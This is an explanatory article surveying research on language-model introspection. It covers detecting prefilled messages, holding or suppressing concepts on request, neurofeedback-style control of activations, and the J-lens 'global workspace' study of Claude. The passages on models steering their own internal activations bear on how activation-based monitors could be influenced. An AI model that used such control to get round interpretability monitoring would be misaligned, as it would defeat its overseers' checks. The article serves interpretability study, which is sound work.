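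A model can correctly judge whether it wrote a prefill by using cues unrelated to its intentions or style. In records of software tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim the successful attempts as their own. The testing software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in another model's messages, and Opus 4.5 used the tags as a sign that it had not written the messages. Removing the tags changed how often models disowned them.

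Wang and colleagues also tested whether models notice prefills without being asked about them, which bears on Lindsey's claim that models use this ability naturally. They replaced assistant messages in existing conversations and asked the models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the replacement, and they did so rarely. In one case, after a prefilled confession to fraud, Opus 4.5 objected that the earlier responses were "not things I would actually say". It could have made this judgement about its character without any record of what it had intended.

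## Holding a concept in mind on request

The fourth experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests whether a model can change its internal state when asked. Lindsey asks the model to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then uses the concept vector for that word to measure its presence in the model's activations, without injecting anything.

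### Measuring a thought that nobody injected

Lindsey measured how strongly the model represented a word by the cosine similarity between its activation h and the word's concept vector v:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| × |v|)

The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the invented activation (1, 4, 0) and the "bread" vector (2, 0, 1) from earlier, the dot product is 2 and the lengths are about 4.1 and 2.2, so the cosine similarity is 0.22. For the activation (5, 4, 2), it is 0.80. Doubling every number in that activation would not change the similarity, because it depends only on direction.

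A single cosine similarity is hard to interpret, since a concept vector may be somewhat similar to almost any activation. Lindsey therefore used the cosine similarities for a set of unrelated words as a baseline.

When he told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums, its representation of "aquariums" rose well above this baseline while it wrote its unrelated sentence. When he told it not to think about them, the representation was much weaker but still slightly above zero. The representation peaked at certain tokens, in no obvious pattern, and varied considerably between sentences and words.

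All the Claude models represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. Most also represented it above baseline when told not to. The gap between the two instructions was typically larger in the older and less capable models, whereas the most capable models were the best at detecting injected thoughts.

Merely mentioning a word could make a model represent it, so Lindsey tried other prompts that contain the word in a positive or negative phrase.

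| Positive and negative versions of the prompt | Difference in how strongly Opus 4.1 represents the word |
|---|---|
| Think, or don't think, about the word | Clear |
| The model will be rewarded, or punished, if it thinks about the word | About the same |
| There is, or is no, such thing as the word | Much weaker or absent |
| The user often, or doesn't often, thinks about the word | Much weaker or absent |
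| The model will be rewarded, or punished, if the user thinks about the word | Much weaker or absent |

The last row is the most informative control. It includes the word and mentions both thinking about it and a reward or punishment, but it gives the model no reason to think about the word. The gap therefore depends on what the model is asked to do, not just on whether the wording is positive.

In Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation fell to baseline by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above baseline at that layer. Lindsey compares this to a "motor impulse", as if these models were closer to saying the word aloud.

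Cosine similarity also drops when something else is added to the activation, so the fall doesn't show that the newer models removed the word. If a later layer changes (5, 4, 2) to (5, 20, 2), the dot product with the "bread" vector is still 12, but the cosine similarity falls from 0.80 to 0.26. Lindsey suggests that something similar may explain the fall. More capable models may be more certain of the next token, and their representation of that token may outweigh everything else in the last layers.

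### Control without introspection

Lindsey isn't surprised that a model represents "aquariums" while writing about something else. Some attention heads probably attend to all earlier tokens to some extent, and so carry traces of the word forward. But the effect of the instruction still needs explaining.

Lindsey proposes that the model computes how much attention a piece of text deserves and stores the result in the attention keys, where it attracts attention heads or keeps them away. The instruction "Think about aquariums" would add a tag that attracts them. A promised reward would add the same tag, which would explain why rewards work about as well as instructions. The model probably developed this tagging for requests to talk about a topic and may reuse it for requests to think about one. Lindsey did not trace this mechanism in Claude.

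On this account, the model doesn't need to know what it is representing, just as someone asked to raise their heart rate can run up the stairs without feeling their pulse. Lindsey's test doesn't require the model to describe its state.

### Learning to raise or lower a score

Five months before Lindsey's paper, *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong et al., 2025) tested both monitoring and control using neurofeedback, a method borrowed from neuroscience. In neurofeedback, people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn to change that score. For example, they might try to lower a fear score while looking at pictures of spiders.

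Ji-An and colleagues gave models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 series sentences that describe moral or immoral behaviour in the first person. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence, measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction, and labelled the sentence 1 or 0 accordingly. They showed the model up to a few hundred labelled sentences without explaining what the labels meant.

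The researchers chose the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences, as well as principal components, which are the directions along which the activations varied most. Many of the principal components had no clear meaning.

In the reporting task, the model had to label a new sentence. Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples. It did best with the moral direction, and it did better with the first few principal components than with later ones. It still fell well short of what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than their activations have.

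In the explicit control task, the model had to write a new sentence whose activations matched a given label. The researchers measured success by Cohen's d:

d = (mean score when aiming for 1 − mean score when aiming for 0) / standard deviation

If the mean scores were 3 and 1 and the standard deviation were 2, d would be 1. The effect was again largest for the moral direction, and it was larger for early principal components than for late ones.

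But control was imprecise, because the prompts also moved the activations along directions they did not target. Prompts that targeted an early principal component usually moved the activations along it less than prompts that targeted other directions did. This is easier to explain if the model was writing a certain kind of sentence, and its activations changed as a result, than if it was adjusting the quantity behind the labels.

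### Reading the sentence instead of the state

A model can also label sentences correctly without using information about its own activations. If sentences about telling a baby "I love you" are labeled 1 and sentences about telling it "I hate you" are labeled 0, the model can learn the rule from the text, as any reader could. Singh and colleagues, who hold that a test of introspection must not be solvable from the input alone, tested this possibility in two ways.

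For the principal components, simple classifiers were trained on the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer processes them, so the classifiers used nothing the model computed later. Given the same number of examples, they predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. This shows that the task does not require access to internal states, though it doesn't show how the models solved it.

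For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral and immoral labels before computing the direction. The resulting direction is arbitrary but well defined, so a model that could observe its activations along any direction could still learn to report its activations along this one. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common answer. This is strong evidence against a general ability to observe activations, but weaker evidence against the narrower ability that Ji-An and colleagues claim, because an arbitrary direction might lie outside the part of the activations that models can monitor.

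Singh and colleagues apply the same objection to control. If a model infers from the examples that label 0 means immoral behaviour, it can write an immoral sentence, and its activations will change accordingly. This requires only control over what it writes, which models are known to have.

Ji-An and colleagues also included an implicit control task, in which they supplied the sentence so that the model could not affect its score by choosing its words. Lindsey argues that the activations may still shift because the model is preparing to produce the kind of text the examples suggest. He accepts that his own experiment has a similar weakness, which he tried to reduce by making clear that the model did not have to write anything about the word.

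*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the labelling method to test whether models can report which of two conflicting beliefs is stronger. For example, a model may have learned in training that the capital of France is Paris, while the prompt claims it is Rome. Here too, Singh and colleagues could match the models' accuracy using only the input. Classifiers that saw just two of the names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models.

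The belief study also contains a test that such classifiers could not pass. The researchers left the text unchanged but replaced part of the model's internal state with one that encoded the false belief. The model's reports shifted, so they depend on the internal state. But the new state may have given later layers the same information a different text would have, and the model could have classified that information without representing it as its own belief.

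Two later studies address control directly. *In-Context Neurofeedback* argues that the earlier successes don't rule out superficial mechanisms, because those experiments did not ensure that the model had privileged access to what it was supposed to control. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model's score could move in the right direction over a conversation.

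- Whoever writes the sentences learns from the earlier scores which kinds of sentence work.
- The model chooses its sentences by consulting its own activations.
- The model changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it.

Only the second and third count as control over activations. To separate them from the first, the researchers can have a different model write the sentences. That model sees the same scores but can't access the activations behind them, so it can't succeed by consulting those activations. As the title indicates, the study found only limited control.

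### Finding the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers returned to the question with a new measurement method. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems, and people have conscious access only to the small amount of information that enters a shared workspace and is broadcast to those systems. The researchers looked for something in Claude with a function similar to this workspace's.

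They searched for internal representations that the model is in a position to put into words, using a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change to an activation affects the final activations at the same token and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one text and leaves the model's general tendencies. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the lens then gives each word a score:

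score = u · (J h)

Here h is the activation, J is the table of average effects, and u is the word's fixed vector in the model's output step. Without J, this would be the logit lens, which works poorly in earlier layers because they represent information differently from the last layer.

The J-lens also gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it held readable content from about 38% of the way through the layers until shortly before the end. In the last layers, the lens mostly showed the next token.

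### Reporting what is in the J-space

To test whether reports depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "soccer". When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "rugby".

They then made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps in fourteen categories.

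| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-space content held fixed | 0% |

The injection test on Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's response was prefilled with a claim of detection, showed the same pattern. The small part of the vector led the model to name the concept nearly as often as a pure J-lens direction did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength. If this holds for the models in Lindsey's experiments, most of each vector he injected contributed little to naming the concept, though it might still have contributed to detection.

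Some attention heads seem to carry this content from one token to another. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads that did this most strongly, the model's rate of naming injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

The researchers acknowledge that the link between the J-space and the model's reports is partly built in, because they chose its directions for their effect on what the model says. They did not select for the model's ability to change the contents of the J-space on request, so whether it can do so is a more open question.

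### Changing the J-space on request

Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words for the activity, such as "thinking" and "imagery". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Neither task was detectable in the copied sentence.

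This adds to Lindsey's result because "nine" is an intermediate step that the model had to compute, whereas attention could have copied "aquariums" forward from his prompt.

Over many trials, the researchers counted how often the target reached the top of the lens's ranking at any layer and token. This almost never happened when the target wasn't mentioned. They compared four ways of mentioning it.

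| How the prompt treats the target | How often it reaches the top of the lens |
|---|---|
| Mentions it without an instruction | On most trials |
| Tells the model to focus on it | Only modestly more often |
| Forbids the model to think about it | About as often as a mention |
| Describes it as irrelevant to the task | Well below a mention, in every model |

Most of the effect of "focus on citrus fruits" therefore comes from bringing up the subject. The measure may hide some of the instruction's influence, because a faint representation that reaches the top once counts as much as a strong one that stays there. The clearest evidence of control is in the last row, where the model represents a concept less than after a bare mention. The table also helps explain why most of the models Lindsey tested still represented a word when told not to think about it, since the instruction itself had to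 mention the word.

The table covers the tests with categories and arithmetic. The wording of the instructions affected results much more in a harder test, which required silently counting the characters in a line of text. Across different wordings, the share of correct numbers in Opus 4.5's readouts ranged from 14% to 56%.

Another experiment tested whether instructions change the model's whole representation of a text or mainly the J-space. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. The lens score for "Python" rose by several standard deviations. They also used a separate measure of how Python code differs from other code, with its J-space part removed. It stayed within about one standard deviation of its usual level, whereas real Python code moved such measures by three to six. Results were similar for verb tense, parts of speech and capital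 letters. The instruction seems to have added the idea of Python without making the model represent the code as Python.

The model could also hold two concepts at once, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, sometimes at the same token. Combining a concept with arithmetic was harder. The two hardly ever appeared at the same token, and the answer appeared near the top of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95%.

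### Avoiding a thought and noticing failure

A model may need to represent a concept to avoid it. In one test, a sentence implied France without naming it, and the researchers asked the model to name either that country or a different one. After they removed the "France" direction from the earlier workspace layers, the model could still name France when asked to. But when asked for a different country, it answered "France" about five times as often as before. This suggests that the model uses an early representation of the concept to keep it out of the answer.

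The researchers also told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about 40 things, including the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared, on 93% of trials in the finished model and 17% in the base model, as did "damn", on 82% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when either model was told to think about the concept.

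Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". The paper it summarizes tentatively calls the words a trace of metacognition but does not show that the failure causes them. Suppression almost always failed, so there were hardly any successes to compare. The instruction alone might bring up the idea of failing, since people often say that they can't stop thinking about something. A better test would use prompts that sometimes succeed and check whether "damn" appears only on the failures.

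### Objections to the workspace comparison

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace* describes two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, as neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory behind the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges. Their commentary therefore includes some criticism that the final paper had already taken into account.

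Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that language models differ from the brain in several ways. In global workspace theory, specialised systems compete to enter the workspace, which broadcasts back to them through loops. A language model has no such loops within a single pass through its layers, and they did not find clearly separate specialised systems. They think that a long stack of layers may serve the same function as the loops, but they don't know whether the difference matters. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

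The lens can only show concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and some concepts may not appear at all. It also lists words without showing how they fit together, and the researchers couldn't make sense of the list at some layers and tokens. If a concept is missing from the readout, the model may still represent it in a form the lens can't show.
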